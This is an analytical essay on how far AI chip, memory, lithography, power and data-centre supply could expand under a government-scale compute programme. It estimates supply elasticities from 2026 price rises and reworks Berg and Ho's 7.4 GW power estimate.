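Higher prices show most clearly in memory. AI servers use both HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, and ordinary DRAM, the working memory of any computer. SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two common types of DRAM at four and five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. By May it reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Samsung's average DRAM price rose by more than 90 percent in a single quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI's Big Guns Have a Serious Inflation Problem*, a republished Bloomberg article. The increases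 slowed later. According to Akash Network, TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise another 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter.

The same article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory could take 30 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8 percent in 2024. Their capital spending was roughly $290 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI's trend implied $770 billion for 2026, so memory spending would grow about tenfold, from $23 billion to $230 billion. If memory prices rose fivefold, the companies would get only twice as much memory.

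Even part of that doubling came from diverted supply rather than new production. Memory makers have been giving data centres priority over phones, consoles and PCs, and forecasters expect smartphone sales to fall by about 13 percent in 2026. But some of the extra money paid for more and faster memory on newer AI chips, which helps them run large models but is not counted in H100e.

The profits have gone to companies whose products are in short supply. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, reported a record operating margin of 72 percent for the first quarter of 2026, so it kept 72 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs. If that whole margin were scarcity rent, it would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.4.

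Nvidia's gross margin, calculated before subtracting research and other overheads, is about 75 percent. It has been high for years, so it is poor evidence that prices rose during the boom, but it shows how far chip prices exceed production costs. Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs but does not pay a designer's margin. In Epoch AI's data, its TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

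Some of the price pressure spread from memory to whole servers. SemiAnalysis reports that manufacturers raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and that some cloud operators delayed or dropped projects as a result. Akash Network relays reports that Nvidia's systems will cost 15 to 17 percent more in early 2027. Meta raised the midpoint of its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion, mostly because of component costs. Microsoft expected higher component prices to account for $25 billion of its $190 billion in full-year spending. The same purchases would otherwise have cost $165 billion, so prices rose by an average of about 15 percent across everything it buys.

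### The supply elasticity these figures imply

Solving the earlier price formula for the supply elasticity, e, gives it in terms of two observable numbers:

e = ln(growth in spending) / ln(rise in price) − 1

The formula cannot use the data for 2023 to 2025, because better chips and new factories made computing power cheaper while spending rose.

The year 2026 is a better test because demand jumped while Nvidia was between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4 times. Three estimates of the price rise seem defensible. The lowest is Microsoft's 15 percent. The second is about 24 percent, which compares Microsoft's figure with the 7 percent fall that would have been expected if prices had followed the H100's decline from 2024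 to 2025. The highest is Epoch AI's figure of 30 percent for rents.

It is harder to decide how much of the spending growth to count. One option is to count all of it, taking 70 percent as the normal yearly rate. Another is to count only the growth that suppliers had not expected. In the spring of 2026 the cloud companies forecast growth of about 70 percent, and suppliers had presumably planned for it, so only spending beyond that would have pushed prices up. Spending in the autumn was 28 percent higher than it would have been with 70 percent growth.

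| Price rise | Elasticity, counting all 70% growth | Elasticity, counting only the unexpected 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 24% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 1.0 | below zero |

If the middle column is 15 percent, about a quarter of the growth in spending went into higher prices, and if it is 24 percent, two fifths did. The result in the last cell is impossible, which suggests that rents are the wrong price to compare with spending on new hardware, for the reason given above.

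Which column applies to a government depends on how much warning suppliers get. If a government announced a budget today and spent it within a year, the spending would come on top of private growth that suppliers have already planned for, so the right-hand column is the better guide. If suppliers saw the programme coming several years ahead, the result would be closer to the middle column.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Microsoft's bill includes buildings, so hardware alone probably rose by more than 15 percent, and Microsoft made its forecast before the autumn surge. Both suggest a lower elasticity. But memory makers had recently taken heavy losses, so part of the rise in memory prices may be a recovery that would have happened even with less AI spending. SemiAnalysis also describes cloud operators hurrying to buy before prices rose again, which raises prices for a while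 but is weak evidence of how much factories can produce.

A mobilization-scale budget that matched all other buyers' spending would buy 17 percent less compute than at the old price if the elasticity were 2.8, 32 percent less at 0.8 and about 45 percent less at 0.15. However, spending in 2026 was only 28 percent higher than expected, and nobody has yet seen how the industry responds to an unexpected doubling.

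## How fast can the output of AI chips be raised?

If spending on AI chips doubled unexpectedly, the orders would go to a small number of factories. Each chip passes through several of them, so the factory with the least spare capacity limits total output. Some capacity can switch from phone and laptop chips to AI chips within months. Adding new capacity usually takes two years or more, and the companies that build machines for new factories also need time to expand.

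### From silicon wafer to server

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines add and remove thin layers of material in thousands of steps until the wafer carries dozens of processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest patterns. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced processors. The industry labels each generation of chip technology with a length in nanometres (nm). Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips belong to the 5 nm family, its new Rubin chips use 3 nm, and TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025.

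Once the processors have passed their tests, TSMC mounts each one beside its HBM, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, puts both on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The finished units go through a last round of tests before they are installed in servers.

A single chip gets through all this fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, and about eight more for packaging, assembly and final tests. Capacity is the harder problem. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for wafers, memory and packaging with the companies' own plans. ASML's plans come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and TSMC's from the transcript of its October earnings call published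 in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. The date for new memory fabs comes from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis.

| Stage | Recent output or capacity | Planned growth | Time to add capacity | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 44 in 2025, about 65 in 2026 | about 85 in 2027, perhaps 110 in 2028 | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery | ASML only |
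| Advanced processor wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 | four new 3 nm fabs by 2028; 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 | 2 years to upgrade a fab, 3 to 5 for a new one | TSMC, about 90% |
| HBM | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | few useful new fabs before late 2027 or 2028 | about 2 years for a fab | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| CoWoS packaging | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026 | about a year to double, judging by 2025 | TSMC |

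A stage of chip production can grow quickly when the work is relatively simple, as packaging did. It was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC raised its packaging capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory then became the limit, partly because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

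Production of processor wafers also rose by more than half in a year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 2.5 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates these figures by dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so any price rise would be counted as extra wafers. Some of the growth also probably came from using idle production lines.

Servers have many more suppliers, but they can run short of parts too. AI systems that plan and carry out tasks need more ordinary processors (CPUs) to coordinate the work. Morgan Stanley estimates that they need one CPU for every AI chip, while chatbots needed one for every twelve, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* (April 2026). TSMC makes many of those CPUs on the same lines as AI chips. Dylan Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to CPUs because it expects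 steadier demand for them.

### Taking capacity from phones and computers

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to divert production capacity from other products. How much can be diverted depends on how much of the capacity at each stage of production AI already uses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. An AI buyer could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but more packaging had to come from new lines because few other customers were using the existing ones.

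For processors, the room to shift capacity from other products to AI chips is shrinking. Smartphones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and CPUs, brought in 68 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing could grow by about 15 percent if phone makers gave up half their share, and by about 31 percent if they gave up all of it. AI chips could also displace other chips within high-performance computing, but AI servers need many of those too. Dylan Patel's firm expects Nvidia alone to hold more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027.

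Memory makers have more to divert, because HBM is made from the same DRAM that phones and computers use. But a wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte AI gains takes three or four gigabytes from phones and laptops. Dylan Patel says at one point in the interview that no more memory can be diverted from phones and PCs, and at another that falling phone sales will free more for AI. He gives figures for the second claim. Consumer devices still take more than half of all memory, and he expects smartphone sales to drop from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Other forecasters expect a much smaller drop of 13 percent in 2026.

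If he is right and consumer devices end up using half as much memory, that would free about a quarter of the industry's DRAM capacity. If data centres already use the half that consumer devices don't, their supply would grow by 50 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because cheap phones with little memory would disappear first.

A 50 percent gain is large but can happen only once. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that produces the same gain in a little over five months. Private buyers are already using up this reserve, so less of it will be left for a government that starts bidding in 2027 or 2028.

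Older factories might also add to output. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested making AI chips on 7 nm lines, since most of the progress from Nvidia's 2020 A100 to its Blackwell chips came from better designs and number formats. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects a heavy performance penalty, because a large model runs on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He says that when serving users at high speed, Blackwell chips run some models up to 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, although the two come from similar production lines. The penalty might be smaller for training, but every 7 nm chip would still need memory and packaging.

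### Why a new fab takes years

Apart from diversion, making more chips requires more fabs. In remarks quoted by SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Construction is slow partly because tiny particles ruin chips, so the clean rooms have to replace all their air about every three seconds. ASML also has to assemble each EUV machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer on several planes, then rebuild and test it there, which takes many months. Engineers then have to tune a process with thousands of steps until most of the chips on a wafer work.

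Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and preparation. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, mostly spent waiting for equipment. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, so a sudden increase in spending produces buildings well before the chips to fill them.

TSMC can sometimes beat Wei's rule of thumb. In October 2026 it said it would add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, southern Taiwan, and start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It may have begun preparing before the announcement. The site also has other fabs, trained workers and suppliers nearby, which a new American site would lack. TSMC's second Arizona fab is built and engineers are now installing its machines, but production will not start until the third quarter of 2027.

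Manufacturers can also get more output from their existing fabs. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work and moving production between generations. ASML sells upgrades that speed up machines already in use. These measures take less time than building a new fab, but each adds a limited amount of output.

Memory makers have fewer options because they built almost no new fabs for three to four years. According to Dylan Patel, this makes clean-room space the industry's tightest limit in 2026 and 2027, since there is nowhere to put more machines. Micron has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older kinds of chips. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 percent in 2026, so they are equipping the space they have. Most of the resulting output will arrive later than a government in a hurry would want.

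### Why suppliers hold back

The Economist compared the 2026 spending plans of five cloud companies with those of about 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. Since 2024 the cloud companies had raised their spending by 190 percent, from $234 billion to $677 billion, while the hardware makers had raised theirs by 45 percent, from $153 billion to $223 billion. The Economist considered this gap the core of the supply problem.

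Comparing percentage increases in capital spending makes the gap between cloud companies and chipmakers look wider than it is, though the gap is real. A cloud company's capital spending mostly buys chips for immediate use, while a chipmaker's buys factories that produce for many years. If a manufacturer has equipment worth 100, of which 10 wears out each year, investing 20 increases its capacity by 10 percent a year. Raising investment by 45 percent, to 29, increases capacity by 19 percent. A modest increase in investment can thus nearly double the growth of supply, but 19 percent is still far below what AI buyers want.

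Manufacturers have good reasons to be cautious about adding capacity. Memory makers lost money in 2023 after a boom ended in falling prices, and they stopped building. Makers of gas turbines expanded in the early 2000s for a surge in electricity demand that never came, and the surplus nearly bankrupted some of them. A chipmaker today faces a similar risk. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, takes three years to build and then earns $5 billion a year above its running costs. It needs four years at full output to pay for itself, so the company has to expect demand to stay high for seven years from the day it decides to build.

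Few outsiders would promise chipmakers seven years of demand. Before TSMC announced its results in October, market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel it if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, because of funding costs or because AI developers held back new models. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported his comments and mentioned recent calls for a deliberate slowdown in AI development.

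Caution also builds up along the supply chain, because each company plans for less than it expects its customers to need. In Dylan Patel's account, the AI developers know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and some firms further back plan for half. Patel has an interest in this claim, since he sells forecasts to the industry and says that suppliers regularly call his numbers far too high. But it fits how TSMC behaves. The company sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres before it commits to capacity, and its capital spending has fallen from about half of sales in 2022 to a third in 2026.

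However, the caution has weakened during 2026. TSMC began the year planning to spend $52 to 56 billion and now expects to spend $60 to 64 billion. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching even $60 billion would require about $19 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. In April, analysts expected TSMC to spend $65 billion in 2027, and they now expect about $75 billion on average. TSMC also used to stop expanding a generation of technology once it reached its target capacity, but it no longer does.

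### When lithography machines become the limit

Dylan Patel argues that these shortages will pass and that EUV machines will become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to around 2 million.

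An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of new chips each year therefore occupies about three and a half machines. Dylan Patel counted 250 to 300 machines in the world's fabs and expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. That gives about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

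He does not expect ASML to make machines much faster, whatever customers offer. Each machine contains a light source from San Diego that hits droplets of molten tin with a laser, moving stages from Connecticut and Europe, and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. ASML's supply chain has over ten thousand companies.

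In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher who forecasts AI compute, start from similar facts but are more optimistic. They point out that TSMC invested $150 billion over five years in everything it built, while Nvidia earned about $100 billion in 2025 alone using roughly a fifth of TSMC's capacity. If TSMC's investments wear out over five years, Nvidia used about $6 billion of them to produce $200 billion of revenue. They argue that fabs cost little compared with what buyers already pay for chips, so buyers could offer suppliers "a couple of years of outrageous margins" and remove the risk of building. They conclude that people should not underestimate how much supply can grow when buyers pay more.

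Dylan Patel's own figures support the point about cost. A gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, and the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. If ASML doubled the price of its machines, the data centre would cost 2.4 percent more, and nobody would cancel one over that. So the price of EUV machines could rise enormously without reducing demand, and if ASML could not build more of them, the extra money would become economic rent.

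So far, ASML has responded faster than Dylan Patel expected. It plans 85 machines for 2027, where he expected 80, and may reach 110 in 2028, two years earlier than he thought likely. ASML says its planned output will not meet demand in either year, and it is looking for ways to raise 2028 output further. It has also begun charging more, though the higher prices will not have their full effect until 2028.

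Whether lithography limits a state project depends on how many machines are already making chips for private buyers. The next table uses Dylan Patel's figures of three and a half machines and $50 billion per gigawatt. It starts from 275 machines, adds ASML's planned output, and holds that output at 110 a year after 2028. Private spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70 percent a year, the recent rate for the largest cloud companies. The last column adds government spending of 5 percent of US GDP, about $1.6 trillion a year, at present prices.

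| Year | Private spending | Gigawatts of chips | EUV machines in place | Share needed for private AI | Share with the state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 34 | 425 | 28% | 54% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 58 | 535 | 38% | 59% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 98 | 645 | 53% | 71% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 167 | 755 | 77% | 92% |

If AI chips took more than about half of the lithography machines, there would be severe shortages of phones, computers and CPUs. On these numbers, private spending alone reaches that point in 2029, roughly when Dylan Patel expects it, and a state project brings it forward to 2027. Private spending may well grow more slowly than 70 percent a year, which would delay the limit. In 2027 and probably 2028, though, a government would run short of clean rooms and memory before it ran short of lithography machines.

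The 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number. ASML rates its current model at 230 an hour and a new one, due in early 2027, at 260. Many machines in use are older and slower, and fabs presumably run them under less favourable conditions than the ratings assume, but Dylan Patel does not explain the whole difference. If the average machine managed 150 wafers an hour, every share in the table would halve. Patel also leaves out the gains from faster machines. Memory makers hope to adopt a vertical design, 3D DRAM, around the end of the decade, which would need far fewer EUV passes per bit. Better chips will also deliver more FLOP per gigawatt, so computing power can grow even if gigawatts are limited.

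### What state money could change

Paying early moves a buyer up the queue. Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders before Google or Amazon did, and TSMC gave Nvidia most of its 3 nm capacity. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026, according to Dylan Patel. A government that announced a crash programme now would be in Google's position, though with more money. Prepaying would raise its share of the chips within about a year but hardly change the total. Patel doubts that ASML would accept $1 billion from an investor for the right to buy ten machines two years later.

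Purchase guarantees address the suppliers' main fear, that the boom will end. In the example of the $20 billion fab, the government could promise to buy $5 billion of output a year, net of running costs, for the first four years. The promise would cost nothing if the boom continued and other customers bought the chips, but up to $20 billion if it ended. This might persuade a cautious company to build if it trusted later governments to keep the promise.

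Investment in chip production is small relative to a mobilization-scale budget. The 50 suppliers in The Economist's survey planned to invest $223 billion in 2026, or 0.7 percent of US GDP. Doubling that would take a smaller share of GDP than the United States once spent on Apollo. All the EUV machines that ASML might make in 2028 would cost about $30 billion at present prices, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Spending 1 percent of GDP on factories and machines could eventually increase compute more than spending 5 percent on bidding for chips.

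The extra capacity would arrive slowly, however. Fabs funded by a guarantee signed in 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output a year or two later. They would need machines that ASML has not yet planned to build, and helping ASML means paying for expansion at Zeiss and other specialised firms. ASML is only now working out how to raise its output in 2028, so an expansion probably takes about two years to produce machines. Installing them and bringing them up to full output takes at least another year, so money given to machine makers in 2027 would add chips in about 2030.

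Funding a new chipmaker would probably take longest to raise output. Elon Musk has proposed a "Terafab" that would produce more computing power a year than the whole industry does now. The Economist did not expect production before 2028, and then at a fraction of that scale. Dylan Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but would struggle to develop the manufacturing process, which took TSMC, Samsung and Intel decades of experience. TSMC is discussing the project with Musk and says it would have to run any shared factory itself.

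Private buyers have already started to do some of this. Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. To the extent that they would have paid anyway, public money adds nothing. A state has the clearest advantage where private investors want to see returns before they commit. Epoch AI argues that investors scale up in steps, waiting for the results of each one, and estimates that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute. A government could order the next step before seeing returns from the last one, which would save the waiting time but not the construction time.

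## Can power and data centres keep up with the chips?

A chip adds no compute until someone installs it in a building with electricity, cooling and network links. Whichever input is scarcest limits the compute a buyer can use, and spending more on the others adds nothing until that shortage eases. Because electricity is often the hardest to arrange, developers measure data centres in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five AI data centres were due to reach that size during the year.

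### The scarcest input

Suppose a country's AI companies receive 6 GW of chips a year and open 6 GW of powered data centres to house them. The government then spends enough to double chip deliveries to 12 GW, but builders and utilities can raise new powered capacity by only a third, to 8 GW. The usable compute added that year also rises by only a third.

The remaining 4 GW of chips are in storage. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, these chips and their servers cost about $120 billion. If they last five years, each month in storage wastes about $2 billion of their value. A projection based on deliveries would put the year's new compute at 12 GW, 50% more than the 8 GW actually added.

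If builders open 12 GW of new capacity the next year, the government can install the 4 GW of chips it has in storage and buy only 8 GW more. But it would have done better to wait a year and buy better chips for the same money.

Replacing old chips would partly solve the problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, so a new chip does about 2.7 times as much work per watt as one three years older. If data-centre owners replaced 4 GW of three-year-old chips with the stored ones, the net gain would equal about 2.5 GW of new chips. The year's usable addition would then be 75 percent larger than before, instead of 33 percent.

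Many older buildings, however, lack the cooling and wiring that the new chips need. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027.

### Lead times

When AI companies need power quickly, most turn to natural gas. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to make steam that drives a second turbine. Simple-cycle plants leave out the second turbine, so they waste more fuel, but suppliers can deliver them sooner.

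The table's gas figures come from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, as reported by Schick (2026) in *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy*, and from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). The transformer row uses company figures from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* and *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the wait for grid connections and the typical construction time, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the range of construction times.

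| Equipment or step | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 5 years in 2025, up from 3.5 in 2023 | up 49% over the same period |
| Small simple-cycle turbine | 18 to 24 months | in some cases over 50% more than combined-cycle |
| Transformers, switchgear and substations | GE Vernova's backlog equals nearly 3 years of sales | order prices up by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 |
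| Grid connection for a large new power source | more than 5 years | varies by site |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | about 2 years, with a range from just over 1 to 3.6 | $44 to 50 billion per gigawatt |

The backlog figure is a rough guide to waiting times, because it is GE Vernova's $41 billion of unfilled equipment orders divided by the quarterly sales of the whole division that makes grid equipment. Some customers will wait much less than three years, and others longer.

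Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, dominate the market for large gas turbines. Customers ordered 38 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, while the world's factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said late in 2026 that the company was already selling delivery slots for 2030 and 2031, and several for 2032. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the company had reached the limit of what it could add in the short term, according to *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises* (Steitz, 2026).

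Both companies are expanding. Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 GW a year in 2024 to more than 30 GW by 2028, and GE Vernova aims for 30 GW by 2030. But deliveries can fall well short of plans. GE Vernova had said it would be building 20 GW a year by 2026, but in the second quarter it shipped only 3 GW, equivalent to 12 GW a year. Deliveries vary by quarter, so that may understate its pace.

Turbine prices have risen less than the queues would suggest, so manufacturers seem to be rationing mainly by making customers wait. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost 10 to 20 percent more than comparable ones did at the end of 2025. But JPMorgan thinks a combined-cycle plant could cost three times as much in 2031 as in 2025.

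AI is only part of the demand for turbines. Data centres account for about a quarter of Siemens Energy's turbine backlog, and Gulf governments have ordered more turbines since the war with Iran exposed their power stations to attack. A state project could therefore buy other customers' places in the queue, much as an AI company can outbid phone makers for chips, but some other power user would then go short.

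### What a premium can buy

Power is a small part of the cost of compute. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean put generating equipment at about 7 percent of a data centre's cost. *The IEA Weighs in*, a climate newsletter, cites an IEA estimate that energy will account for about 20 percent of capital spending related to data centres until 2030, a share that presumably includes more than generators. On either estimate, a buyer who can afford the chips can also pay far more than the usual price for electricity.

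In his interview, Dylan Patel put the cost of combined-cycle plants at about $1,500 per kilowatt and that of faster alternatives at up to $3,500. For a one-gigawatt site, the faster option would add up to $2 billion to a total of around $50 billion. Patel also calculated that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

A gigawatt of hardware worth $30 billion loses about $500 million worth of its working life each month it sits idle, so the extra $2 billion pays for itself if the power comes on four months sooner.

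The same reasoning applies to turbine factories. The three largest manufacturers expect to earn about $100 billion from selling roughly 100 GW of turbines over five years. If AI companies paid twice that, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' current capital spending, according to Patel and Dean.

But there are some delays that no buyer can shorten. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, ordered slightly less than 8 GW of gas equipment from GE Vernova for one site in Ohio and has already paid more than half the price. Shipments will not rise much before 2028 and 2029. Strazik said GE Vernova needs no further capital to meet current demand. It expects to install about 80 percent of the machines for its expansion by the end of 2027, and each then takes six to twelve months to reach its planned output. A government offering money in 2027 could move up the queue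 but would have little effect on how many turbines GE Vernova makes in 2028.

### Generating power on site

Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power at the data centre. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site into operation in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Dylan Patel counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including makers of truck-type engines, ship engines, converted jet engines and fuel cells. He expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power by the end of the decade, and says these technologies together will supply hundreds of gigawatts.

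The IEA is far more cautious, expecting on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030. Using satellite images, it found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. The IEA says a site without grid backup also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Because turbines are scarce, it doubts that generating on site is necessarily faster.

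The two forecasts differ partly because Patel counts orders that manufacturers have received, while the IEA looks at construction, which starts later. Some customers will also order from several suppliers and later cancel some of those orders. A government that needed power within two years would probably get more from small engines and turbines than the IEA's figures imply, but it would be unwise to count on all the capacity Patel forecasts.

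Electricity grids also have spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build for the hottest or coldest days. A Duke University study estimated that US grids could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent. According to Epoch AI, this would mean partial cuts spread over about 85 hours a year. With cuts of 1 percent, the study's estimate rises to 126 GW.

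That power would be very cheap, since the owners would lose almost no compute. Google has already accepted such terms in Indiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI worries that the estimate is too optimistic at this scale, and the US Secretary of Energy's advisory board told the government that flexible demand does not remove the need for new power plants, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. The rules for connecting such customers are also hard to change. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed its own version of such rules, technology companies objected that it might force them to take part. A government may have an advantage here regardless of its budget, because it can change the rules.

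### Local and regional limits

Local and regional obstacles are harder to see in national totals. Texas's main grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. In 2025, PJM, the grid operator for an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, failed to buy as much future generating capacity as it expected to need. In October 2026, dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* reported that some US regions had halted construction of new data centres because their grids or power plants were near their limits.

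Residents can block projects too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, one of the sites in OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, and opposition to a site in Michigan. Some of the anger is about electricity bills. An independent monitor found that data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts for that increase.

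Building data centres also takes many workers. The site in Abilene, Texas, employs more than 5,000 people to build 1.2 GW. At that rate, 100 GW would take about 417,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects electricians' pay to double or triple again, which would draw in more workers, and builders to assemble more of each data centre in Asian factories. A crash programme would have to hire before many of the new workers had finished training.

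### Berg and Ho's 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho think chips would run short before electricity because they estimate that the project's 27 million H100e would need only 7.4 GW, slightly more than the world's largest nuclear plant can produce. The table reconstructs their calculation from the assumptions in their footnote.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million H100s in servers of eight, each server using 10,200 watts | 1,275 watts per chip | 34 GW |
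| Cooling and electrical losses | 1.1 | 38 GW |
| Later chips do more work per watt, by 40% a year | divide by about 2 | 18.5 GW |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 7.4 GW |

The last step is doubtful. Utilisation belongs in an estimate of FLOP, but it would belong in an estimate of power only if a chip's electricity use fell in proportion to its arithmetic. A chip waiting for data still uses power for its memory and its links to other chips, and moving the data takes power too. A developer also has to size the power supply for the moments when all the chips work at once. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings, which would justify some discount for utilisation, but nothing close to 60 percent.

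Without the 0.4, the figure is 18.5 GW. Even that may be low, because the 1.1 multiplier for cooling and losses is a yearly average for very efficient sites. Epoch AI later estimated that a data centre at peak load needs 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment, and that network switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14 percent. With these factors, Berg and Ho's chips would need about 27 GW.

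An independent check gives similar numbers. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. Its various sales estimates put those chips at 15 to 20 million H100e, or 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per H100e. After two more years of efficiency gains, 27 million H100e would need 21 to 28 GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected a similar figure, 20 to 30 GW, for all US AI data centres by late 2027. Berg and Ho's 27 million H100e are roughly the chips those data centres would hold.

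Their proposed remedies look much weaker against this larger figure. They suggested supplying the project from 8.8 GW of new gas plants that developers planned to open in 2027. Grid planners count on only about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, which leaves 7 GW. That is slightly less than even their own lower estimate of the project's demand, and about a quarter of 27 GW.

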